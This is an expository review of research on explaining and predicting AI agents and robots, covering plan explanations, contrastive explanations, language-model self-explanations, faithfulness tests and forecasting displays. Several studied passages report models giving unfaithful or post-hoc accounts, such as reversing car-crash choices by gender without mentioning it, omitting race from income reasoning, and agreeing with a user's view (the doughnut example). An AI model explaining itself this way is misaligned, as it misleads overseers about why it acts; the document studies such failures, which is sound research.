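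Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded or constructed situations, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet requirements 79% of the time. Many failures came from obscure labels in the robot's records. One kitchen cabinet was stored under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A short dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92%. A model given only the camera image and general background about the robot did considerably worse. The team has not yet tested whether users understand the robot better with these explanations.

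The robot's own model may also be wrong. If its records show a closed drawer as open, it may say, "I can't open the drawer because it is already open." This explanation is faithful to the robot's reasoning even though the drawer is closed. In Besch and colleagues' system, the user can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the software then corrects the robot's records.

### Behaving as expected instead

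The robot can also take the route the user expects. She will then guess its route correctly without any display and have little or nothing to ask about. But the expected route may be worse than another the robot could take, and sometimes it is impossible.

In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, the planner chooses a plan and an explanation together. Subject to the plan being the best one in the user's corrected model, it minimises

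number of corrections + α × extra cost of the plan

where the extra cost is measured against the robot's cheapest plan, and the designer sets α. On the small map, the left corridor needs two corrections and has no extra cost, so it scores 2. The yard needs only one correction, that the right corridor is blocked, but takes three minutes longer, so it scores 1 + 3α. The planner sends the robot through the yard if α is below one third and down the left corridor if α is higher. Here even the least surprising workable route needs some explanation, because the user expects the robot to go right.

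*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) gets a similar effect by treating each message as an action with a penalty. When that penalty rises from 1 to 100, compared with 10 for most physical actions, the planner chooses a route that has a higher physical penalty but needs less explaining. This could make sense for a rover on Mars with a slow radio link, but a robot in an office can say a sentence with almost no effort, so it wastes the three minutes on every trip.

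In the search-and-rescue study, plans that needed less explanation had higher costs. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that matched the commander's old map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best plans.

People asked for explanations less often when the plan matched their map, but still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the difficulty of working out the best route on a map. The exact rates may be unreliable, because the paper reports 447 cases in this comparison, while 27 people judging 12 maps would give 324. Still, it seems clear that someone can fail to realise that a plan is the best one on her own map. The formula above counts only the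 burden on the robot, not her effort.

### Answering "why this and not that?"

A *contrastive explanation* compares what the agent does with an alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes that software add the alternative as a constraint and plan again. If a user asked "Why not the yard?", the software would force the route through the yard, find that it takes 9 minutes, and compare that with 6 minutes for the left corridor. This method needs a planner that accepts new constraints, but not an estimate of the user's beliefs.

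The answer shows how much worse the alternative is, but not why. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) examines a way to find the reason by removing details from the planning problem until the difference in quality is as small as possible. If removing the yard's locked gate from the problem makes the difference disappear, the gate is a good candidate for the explanation. The paper's qualitative study found that people also leave out details when they explain such differences.

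A language model can handle the conversation while the planner computes the answers. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon with too little time for all 19 goals, each worth a number of points. The planner computed which goals conflicted. For example, if someone asked how to find time to cook dinner, the answer might be that the children would have to miss their match. One group chose questions from a fixed list and read template answers. The other group could type questions freely, and a language model translated them for the planner and put the planner's answers into words.

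The two groups did about equally well, averaging 20.5 out of 27 points with templates and 20.8 with the language model. The language-model group rated the explanations as more helpful, but there is no clear sign that the better wording led to better plans. In a check of 100 questions, the language model interpreted 91 correctly. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the planner's answers were correct, and a summary could be wrong even when the planner's answer is right.

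Contrastive explanations can also be made for a policy that outputs one action at a time. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, use a robot on a grid that moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. Their software scores each possible move by the distance the robot can expect to travel afterwards:

score(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)

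Here *s* is the robot's current square, *a* is the move, and the sum runs over the squares *s*′ where the robot may end up. *V*(*s*′) is the expected distance from *s*′ to the destination.

In their example, the expected distance is 6.666 from the robot's current square, 5.555 from the square to the east and 9.999 from the square to the south. Moving east scores 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 = 5.67, and moving south scores 9.67. The difference of 4 is above the designer's threshold, so the software marks the square as critical and explains the move: "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." The software can also give a second kind of reason, based on how many options the robot will have at later critical squares. Moving east leaves four options and moving south leaves two, so the software can describe east as the more flexible choice.

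Chen and colleagues showed 100 people recruited online three maps, each with a route that was presented with six kinds of explanation and with none. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding either of two reasons to a statement of a single move raised rated understanding, but only the reason about distance clearly raised trust. Describing only the critical moves saved time but lowered both ratings compared with describing the whole route, and 58% of participants preferred the whole route, while 26% preferred the critical moves. Combining reasons with critical moves did not raise understanding, although the researchers had expected it to.

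These are all ratings, and no one had to predict a move. The sentences also never name the rejected alternative, so a listener who hears "Because it leads to the shortest route" has to work out what would have happened if the agent had gone south.

The method requires the transition probabilities and the values *V*, which a designer may not have for a trained network. Software can estimate them, or generate explanations from a model fitted to the agent's behaviour, but any errors in the estimate or the model carry over into the explanation. Even with a perfect map, an explanation can misstate why the agent acted. The robot in this study was minimising distance, but a network trained on several rewards might go east because it learned to avoid pedestrians. The explanation "because it leads to the shortest route" would then be wrong about the agent's reason, even though east is the shortest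 route.

### Accounts written by a language model

An agent built on a language model can write its own explanations, and the designer doesn't need access to the agent's internals. This makes the explanations easy to produce, but nothing in the process ties them to a planner's constraints or a table of values.

It matters whether the account comes before or after the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Write *x* for the user's request, *a* for the answer, *r* for reasoning written first and *j* for a justification written afterwards. The two orders are

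reasoning first: *P*(*r* | *x*) × *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*)

answer first: *P*(*a* | *x*) × *P*(*j* | *x*, *a*)

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer only if the reasoning comes first, because it is then one of the inputs to the answer. A model that has already written "right corridor" will go on to justify the right corridor, and it would have justified the left one just as readily if it had written "left corridor".

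*Post-Reasoning* (2026) deliberately uses the second order, with a prompt that tells the model to state its answer immediately and then justify it. In a version that uses training, the model learns to write justifications for answers it is given, and the answers themselves don't contribute to the training signal. The instruction to justify can still affect the answer because the model processes it before answering. *Post-Reasoning* attributes its performance improvements mainly to this effect. A designer might therefore have a good reason to ask for justifications even if no one should read them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

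Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but doesn't always. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer *pre-committed* if it is fixed before the model writes any reasoning. On some tasks, a simple classifier can predict the final answer from the model's internal activity before the reasoning begins.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for calling a software tool, an action many agents take. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of two small open models just before the models began to reason. On two sets of requests, the classifiers separated cases where the model would call a tool from cases where it would not, scoring above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining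 cases, the reasoning may have changed the outcome.

To test whether this early activity affects the decision, the team computed the average difference in activity between the two kinds of case, then added it to the model's internal activity or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the requests and whether the difference was added or subtracted. A similar change based on an unrelated true/false task reversed no decisions. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often supported the new one.

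One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without interference, the model reasoned that it had no way to play music and said so. When the researchers altered its internal activity to push it towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the available tool controlled the volume, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". Someone reading only this second account would think the model had misunderstood the request, and would have no way to know that the researchers had interfered.

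## Testing whether a language model's self-explanation predicts its behaviour

A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. It can be wrong about the cause and still help someone predict what the model will do. Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot. It always picks the quieter corridor, but its self-explanation is that it picked the shorter one. If the shorter corridor is also the quieter one on nine floors out of ten, a person who believes the explanation will predict the route correctly on those nine floors.

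A true explanation can also be useless for predicting what a model will do. When Mayne and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to choose between two equally bad outcomes, it once said it had chosen "arbitrarily". That may well have been true, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next choice. A prediction test therefore shows whether explanations are useful in the situations tested, but it gives only indirect evidence that they are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what determines the model's behaviour.

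Researchers have often tested whether explanations are faithful by adding a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the explanation mentions it. In a summary of their study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that such cues now rarely change the strongest models' answers, and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test of whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour doesn't depend on misleading the model.

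### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues turned records from six datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave the company. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, an original and a slightly changed version.

In each trial, one language model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then took a counterfactual simulation test, in which it predicted how the first model would answer a changed version of the question. It did this both with and without the explanation. The team tested the explanations of 18 models and averaged the results over five predictors.

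| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
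| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. They delivered between 11.0% (Qwen 3 0.6B) and 36.5% (Gemma 3 4B) of the possible improvement, a measure called normalised gain. Larger Qwen models had larger gains, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. More reasoning before answering helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and did not help GPT-5.2.

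Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question, but this explains only part of the shortfall. A predictor that knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalised gain of 91.0%, compared with the 34.9% achieved using its explanations. For Qwen 3 32B, the figures were 77.8% and 35.6%.

The average normalised gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% for the diabetes questions to 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30.4%, so its explanations increased the number of wrong predictions by almost a third.

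### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. Going straight will kill four men in the car, and swerving will kill four women crossing against a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that staying on the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also reversed its choice, after citing a principle against actively causing harm.

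Neither explanation mentioned gender. Both models let the men die in both versions, so a preference for sparing women fits their choices better than the principles they stated. But each model answered each question only once, so any single reversal may be partly due to chance.

Explanations can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the record described a divorced black woman with the same job, the model predicted that she did not. In its original explanation, it had discussed the pay gap between men and women but not race or marital status.

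Across the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "egregiously" unfaithful. This is a little strong, because their count may include cases that the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues think these failures happen mostly because models have trouble describing how they use technical information. Hidden social bias does not seem to be the main cause. In the income questions, the failures were about as common when race, sex or age changed as when they did not. In the breast cancer questions, they were 1.83 times as common when the patient's radiation therapy changed as when it did not.

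### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth provide the main evidence about people, and it is much less encouraging. GPT-4's explanations made their 28 participants far more confident but barely more accurate. Their normalised gain in accuracy was about 5%, less than half the lowest gain for Mayne and colleagues' 18 models.

The result depended on how the question changed. Each row below covers 100 questions.

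| Changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 0.76 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 0.76 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Changes a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 | 11% |
| Reverses an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 2% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0% |
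| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −5% |

Most of these differences are only a few percentage points, so the order of the rows may be partly chance. The low scores are more informative than the order. Even with explanations, people did worse than a coin toss on questions that reversed an assumption.

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that the new question tested. One explanation mentioned that eligible American pupils can get free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer to whether lunch is guaranteed. Explanations were little use when the new question changed a condition on which the original answer depended. One participant read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and had no idea what the model would say once the conditions changed. Some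 explanations made predictions worse, as in the earlier example about mail carriers.

The gap between 5% and 11–36.5% doesn't show that people are worse than language models at using explanations, because the two studies also used different questions and explained different models. GPT-4 is much older than most of the models in Mayne and colleagues' study. A patient's record has a fixed set of features, so an explanation can simply list the ones that mattered, but a question about birds or aeroplanes can change in many more ways.

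Hong and Roth's language-model judges improved far more than the people did, which suggests that the benefit also depends on who reads the explanation. But the judges could decline to guess, while people had to answer every time, so some of the judges' improvement may have come from declining less often.

Without explanations, the judges had a bad habit of assuming that the model would repeat its original answer. When that answer had been wrong and GPT-4 had written the new question, GPT-4's explanations reduced the rate of this assumption by 20 to 30 percentage points.

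In both studies, a short justification was at least as useful as the full reasoning. In Hong and Roth's study, justifications written after the answer helped the judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' explanations, which averaged 135 words, helped predictors more than the models' reasoning, which averaged 722. Someone designing a display can reasonably start with the short justification.

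### Mistakes and other odd behaviour

A supervisor most needs help when a model does something unexpected. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour in replies to real users' requests. An investigating model read up to 30 replies to the same request, picked out something odd, and edited the request to find what caused it.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the familiar names had evidently misled it.

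The team used these experiments to test self-explanations. A predictor read the conversation, with or without the model's own explanation, and judged whether a particular edit would change the odd behaviour. The five predictors ranged from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, did not improve the predictions.

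This does not contradict Mayne and colleagues' result, because the tasks differ. A model can list a patient's age and blood pressure if it used them to reach its answer, but when it misreads a function because of the input names, it presumably hasn't detected the problem, or it would have given the right range. Self-explanations may therefore fail just when a supervisor wants one. The self-driving car's explanations, described earlier, showed the opposite pattern and helped people only in surprising events, but they came from the scores that the car's planner used to choose its path.

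### Whether a model knows more about itself than outsiders do

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used up to three of the best models from each family.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, other model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
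|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models in every family, but the other models' explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. Predictors could therefore have learned most of the same information from another capable model's explanations.

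One case shows what the rest may consist of. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed her low pay and junior position, given her age and education. When her record was changed to show a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

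A model might do better at explaining itself because it has some access to its own internal processing, because it learned about its habits during training, or because it draws on reasoning it wrote before answering. Written reasoning can't fully explain the advantage, since the Gemma models don't produce a separate reasoning text and still had a small one.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict how edits affect Qwen3-8B's behaviour. If Qwen3-8B had private information about itself, it should have done better than Llama. It did not, and it did no worse than Llama when both models predicted Llama's behaviour instead. An earlier study with the same two models and planted cues did find an advantage for self-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile or may need more training data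 to appear.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives stronger evidence of an advantage. A separately trained observer role that shares the model's weights detected misbehaviour with a score of 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing. Two outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647, although another outside model without that training scored 0.828.

Models probably have some useful information about themselves, but the advantage this gives them varies widely between tests. On the questions closest to ordinary decisions, it was a few percentage points. For such questions, a designer who can't get an explanation from the agent itself would lose little by asking another good model for one.

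### Training models to give better explanations

Developers can also train a model so that its explanations match its behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for written reasoning that lets a second model predict its answer correctly. In one version, the first model answers a question with a planted cue and then without it. The second model reads the reasoning from the first attempt and predicts the first model's answer to the question without the cue.

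If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times, usually to make the cue's influence explicit. Training then makes successful reasoning more likely and the misleading original less likely.

On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the predictor detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. On four sets of questions, a score that combines hits and false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points. The training doesn't stop the model from following the cue. In one example, a user asked whether eating her husband's last doughnut was wrong and added that she thought it wasn't. The trained model first explained why most people would disapprove, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model agreed with her both before and after training, but its response gave the reason only after training.

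The method worked much less well on more varied changes to the question, where prediction accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. In two of the four sets, accuracy rose because the model's behaviour had changed, making its answers easier to predict even without the reasoning, and not because its explanations had improved. That could still be useful to someone working with the model.

Training on cues that favour an answer raised the combined score for cues of that kind from 34% to 72%. But training on cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, raised the score for those cues only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also did not see improvements carry over between planted cues and the more varied changes.

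Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, train on a different signal. They rank parts of the input by their estimated influence on the answer and on its explanation, then train the model to prefer explanations for which the two rankings agree. This improved agreement without making the answers less accurate. Training the model to imitate examples from the same data did not improve agreement comparably. Closer agreement should help readers predict the model, but measuring agreement doesn't test whether they can.

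Karvonen and colleagues compared two ways of training a model on their experiments. One version learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a specific edit would change its behaviour, while the other learned to write a full explanation of what causes its behaviour.

The yes/no training worked better. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that it would have changed its verdict on a moral question if the user had not offered an opinion. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false, although the training examples had included no such opinions. On new examples of odd behaviour, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training.

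Training on full explanations produced new explanations that helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. It is unclear whether human readers would be more like the weaker or the stronger predictors. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading explanations, which is a reason to test this kind of training on people before relying on it.

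Asking a trained model about a specific change may therefore be more useful than asking an open "why?" A developer can skip the question with a chatbot and run the changed request, but this is harder with a robot already in a corridor or an agent that has already sent an email.

### From single answers to sequences of actions

Most of these tests concern single answers, but an agent may take dozens of actions. Agent tasks made up about 9% of the main set of conversations that Karvonen and colleagues used. In one, a user asked what goals people set on the video-streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma 3 27B called a tool with the channel name "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, although an observer might assume that it had picked a famous streamer. When the investigator changed that default, the model stopped choosing "xqc".

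Small errors also add up over a long task. With GPT-5.2's explanations, predictors were right about 82% of the time, compared with 72.5% without them. If an agent made ten choices of similar difficulty and the errors were independent, the chance of predicting all ten would be

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14 with explanations, and 0.725¹⁰ ≈ 0.04 without

In practice, prediction errors are unlikely to be independent, and a person watching an agent can correct her expectations as she goes. But even if she gets usefully better at predicting one answer, she may still be unable to predict a whole task.

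An explanation may also become less useful as the agent's situation changes. Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B on records that differed from the original in up to one, three or five features. The normalised gain fell as this limit rose. Each action an agent takes changes its situation a little, so an explanation given at the start may be less useful for predicting step ten than step two.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) covers longer tasks, but it tests whether agents' predictions help the agents themselves rather than people. Language-model agents played games of up to 40 steps and imagined the results of possible actions before choosing one. All three models tested chose correctly more often when they had correctly judged whether an action was possible. The accuracy of the imagined details made a clear difference for only one. In one game, an agent was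 looking for a watch. Of the places it imagined, only the dresser contained one, and the agent never went there. The imagined results still steered it towards likely places and away from shelves it had already searched.

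## Training a predictor on past behaviour and showing its forecasts

People can learn an agent's habits by watching it, even when it has no plan to state, and so can another neural network. Wang and colleagues' cooking-game experiment remains the main test of whether such a network's forecasts help the person working with the agent.

### Building the predictor

The experiment used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and then carry it to a serving point. At each time step, a cook moves one square in any of four directions, interacts with whatever is in front of it, or waits. If both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves.

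The team first recorded the agent playing with a copy of itself, which showed how it behaves when its partner acts as it would. They then recorded it playing with separately trained partners of varying skill, saved when their scores in training reached 35%, 70% and 100% of their best. The recordings totalled about 496,000 time steps, or nearly 28 hours of play at the speed later used with people.

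Next, the team trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the agent's next three actions from the last ten time steps. The network received the state of the kitchen and both cooks' past actions, but nothing from inside the agent. During a game, the interface shows the three predicted actions as a fading trail of arrows and icons along the agent's expected path. If the agent is holding an onion, the player may be able to tell from the arrows "right, right, up" which pot it is heading for.

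Training adjusts the network to maximise this sum over all the recorded moments:

log *F*₁(*y*₁ | *H*, *s*) + log *F*₂(*y*₂ | *H*, *s*) + log *F*₃(*y*₃ | *H*, *s*)

Here *H* is the recent history, *s* is the current state, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the next three actions the agent took. *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ are the probabilities the network gave to those actions. An action given a probability of 90% adds about −0.1 to the sum, while one given 10% adds about −2.3, so confident mistakes lower the sum the most.

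The formula predicts each of the three actions separately, which requires only three sets of six probabilities. Predicting whole sequences would require a probability for each of the 6³ = 216 possible sequences, many of which would rarely appear in the recordings. However, separate predictions ignore how the actions depend on each other. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go "up, up, left", "left, left, left" or "left, up, up". The most likely first action is left, the most likely second action is up, and the most likely third action is left. A display of these actions would show "left, up, left", which the agent never does. This can't happen when there are only two routes and one is more common, because the most likely action at every step is then the one on the more common route.

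### The cooking experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited 87 people to play online and divided them into three groups. One group saw no forecast, one saw random arrows, and one saw the trained predictor's arrows. Each person played ten 80-second games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens. The *self-play* agent had trained only with copies of itself, and was skilled but took little account of its partner. The *co-play* agent had trained with a range of partners and cooperated better. The team removed a few broken games and analysed the remaining 860.

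In four of the five kitchens, teams scored significantly higher with the trained forecasts than with none, whichever agent they played with. The paper doesn't give numbers for the size of the gains. Random arrows made no clear difference to scores, so the benefit came from the information in the forecasts.

The recorded games suggest how the arrows helped. In one, the agent's shortest path was downwards, but it went left because the person was in the way. At a similar spot, the co-play agent took the upper route while the self-play agent took the lower one, where the person was standing. Someone new to these agents could hardly have guessed either choice, but the arrows gave that person time to move.

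The forecasts made no significant difference in the fifth kitchen, Clear Division. There, one cook can fill the pots while the other serves the soup, and their paths hardly cross. Most teams worked this way, and Wang and colleagues explain the result by saying that these teams had few collisions to avoid. The more cooperative agent had no notable advantage in this kitchen either, which fits that explanation. But everyone played the kitchens in the same order, with Clear Division last, so some players may also have learned the agents' habits by then.

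After each game, players rated from 1 to 7 how well they could predict their teammate's intentions. Ratings were higher with the trained forecasts than with random arrows or no arrows. This self-rating was the study's only measure of situation awareness. The researchers didn't ask players to predict a move, and didn't test them with the arrows switched off.

The effect on perceived efficiency was weaker. Players rated the teamwork as more efficient with trained forecasts than with random ones, but not clearly more efficient than with none, even though their scores had improved. People who saw random arrows still tended to rate the predictor 3 or 4 out of 7, so a designer can't rely on users to notice that a forecast is worthless. The tests of the ratings also treat each person's games as independent observations, which probably overstates the certainty of the results. The score comparisons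 within each kitchen don't have this problem.

No group received an explanation or a stated plan from the agent, so the experiment shows that forecasts can help, but not that they help more than explanations would. No one appears to have repeated the experiment, with or without a group that received explanations or plans.

### Forecasts with human partners

The predictor was usually less accurate when the agent's partner was a person. Wang and colleagues report this drop in eight of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, but their published figures show it in seven. The last column below shows how often all three arrows would be right if errors were independent, which is the cube of the accuracy with people.

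| Kitchen | Agent | Accuracy per action, AI partners | Accuracy per action, human partners | All three actions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Self-play | 79.4% | 82.3% | 56% |
| Coordination Ring | Co-play | 89.5% | 86.6% | 65% |
| Double Rings | Self-play | 70.9% | 61.8% | 24% |
| Double Rings | Co-play | 87.6% | 78.3% | 48% |
| Double Counters | Self-play | 73.7% | 65.8% | 29% |
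| Double Counters | Co-play | 85.4% | 76.5% | 45% |
| Matrix | Self-play | 76.1% | 60.4% | 22% |
| Matrix | Co-play | 76.8% | 77.0% | 46% |
| Clear Division | Self-play | 73.4% | 77.9% | 47% |
| Clear Division | Co-play | 91.4% | 83.1% | 57% |

With 78.3% accuracy per action, a predictor could get all three actions in a trail right anywhere from 35% to 78% of the time, so the full trail could be wrong more often than it is right. Errors probably cluster, because a predictor that misses a turn is likely to get the next actions wrong as well, and clustering leaves more trails entirely correct.

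Wang and colleagues suggest that people behave in more varied and random ways than the trained partners did, which puts the agent in situations missing from the recordings. People can also block the agent's path, so even an excellent predictor would make some errors. People who change course after seeing the arrows may cause a few more errors.

The team used AI partners because recording people was too slow and expensive. A delivery robot already in use meets people every day, so its developers could retrain the predictor on those encounters.

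Accuracy alone doesn't explain where the forecasts helped. They improved scores with the self-play agent in Matrix, where they were least accurate, but made no significant difference in Clear Division, where they were much more accurate. Their usefulness apparently also depends on how often people get in the agent's way.

The arrows also don't show the uncertainty in the forecast, but drawing several possible paths can. *SteerUMI* (2026) takes several predicted movements from a robot arm's own policy and overlays them in the operator's headset. If the paths fan out, the operator can see that the next movement is uncertain. A designer could do the same with an outside predictor by sampling from its probabilities, though the predictor would need to forecast whole sequences to avoid impossible routes.

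### Situations missing from the records

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can conclude about how an agent will act in a new situation from its past behaviour alone. The paper assumes that the agent knows the effects of its actions in the familiar setting and chooses whatever it expects to work best. Even then, unlimited records of its past behaviour may not be enough to predict its actions in the new situation.

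In their example, an AI system has learned to choose between two treatments. It must now treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the records, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Among them, treatment A always worked and treatment B worked half the time. The records don't show how the other 60% would respond at the new level, so the agent may expect anything from no successes among them to complete success. Its expected success rate for each treatment must lie between

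lowest = *p* × *r* and highest = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of patients who already had that blood pressure and *r* is the treatment's success rate among them. For A, the range is 0.4 to 1.0. For B, it is 0.2 to 0.8. Because the ranges overlap, two agents with identical records could choose different treatments.

An observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible value is below the other's lowest. If 90% of patients had already had that blood pressure, the ranges would be 0.9 to 1.0 for A and 0.45 to 0.55 for B, and the observer could be sure the agent would not choose B. A predictor like Wang and colleagues' will draw its arrows whether or not the records are enough to determine what the agent will do.

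Explanations could give the observer information here that watching the agent can't. If the medical agent faithfully reported what it expected to work at the new blood pressure, the observer would know which treatment the agent would choose.

A predictor can also estimate what the agent wants and believes. This line of work, called *machine theory of mind*, goes back to a 2018 system that learned to predict agents from their behaviour, but its internal representations were hard to interpret. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that estimates the agent's desires and beliefs separately. The agents were simulated pedestrians who walked to one of 24 places, such as a shop of a type they preferred, and could wrongly believe that some places were closed.

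The predictor takes as input ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five more recent trips, and the path of the current trip so far. From the earlier trips, it estimates the pedestrian's preferences and which places the pedestrian believes are open. A final stage predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. If a pedestrian used to visit one place often but has stopped going, the predictor can infer that the pedestrian thinks it is closed.

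A user can then edit the estimates and rerun the final stage to predict what the agent would do if, for example, it thought a place was closed. When Doering and colleagues changed a pedestrian's preferences, the predicted destinations shifted towards suitable places. Marking a place as closed made it a less likely destination, though the effects were less clear-cut. The predictor did better than one that used only the current path.

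Training required the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs, which the team knew because they had written the simulation. No one has such labels for a trained robot, and a network may not have anything that corresponds neatly to a belief. Doering and colleagues also didn't test whether people find the estimates useful.

For language-model agents, two recent predictors forecast success rather than the next action. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) starts from 500 recorded attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulator. Each of 100 models calculates how likely it would have been to produce the recorded steps, and the method estimates a model's success rate from the rates of models with similar likelihoods. The estimates correlated with actual success rates at 0.88, compared with 0.63 for estimates based on model size. This could help someone choose an agent without running every candidate,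 but it requires access to the models' probabilities. *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts during a task, from the steps so far, whether the attempt will succeed. A supervisor could use this forecast to decide when to look more closely, but not to find out what the agent will do next.

### Displays of a robot's path

In most recent studies of path displays, the display shows the route a robot intends to take, so the studies test stated plans rather than forecasts from an outside model. But a forecast would look much the same to the user, so the results are a guide to how to display one.

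People generally like these displays. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), a virtual-reality study of 18 people, found that pedestrians felt safer, trusted vehicles more and reported less mental effort when each vehicle projected its path onto the ground. *XR-DT* (2025) reports that a mixed-reality display of a robot's planned path raised the robot's average rating for understandability from 2.41 to 4.51 out of 5.

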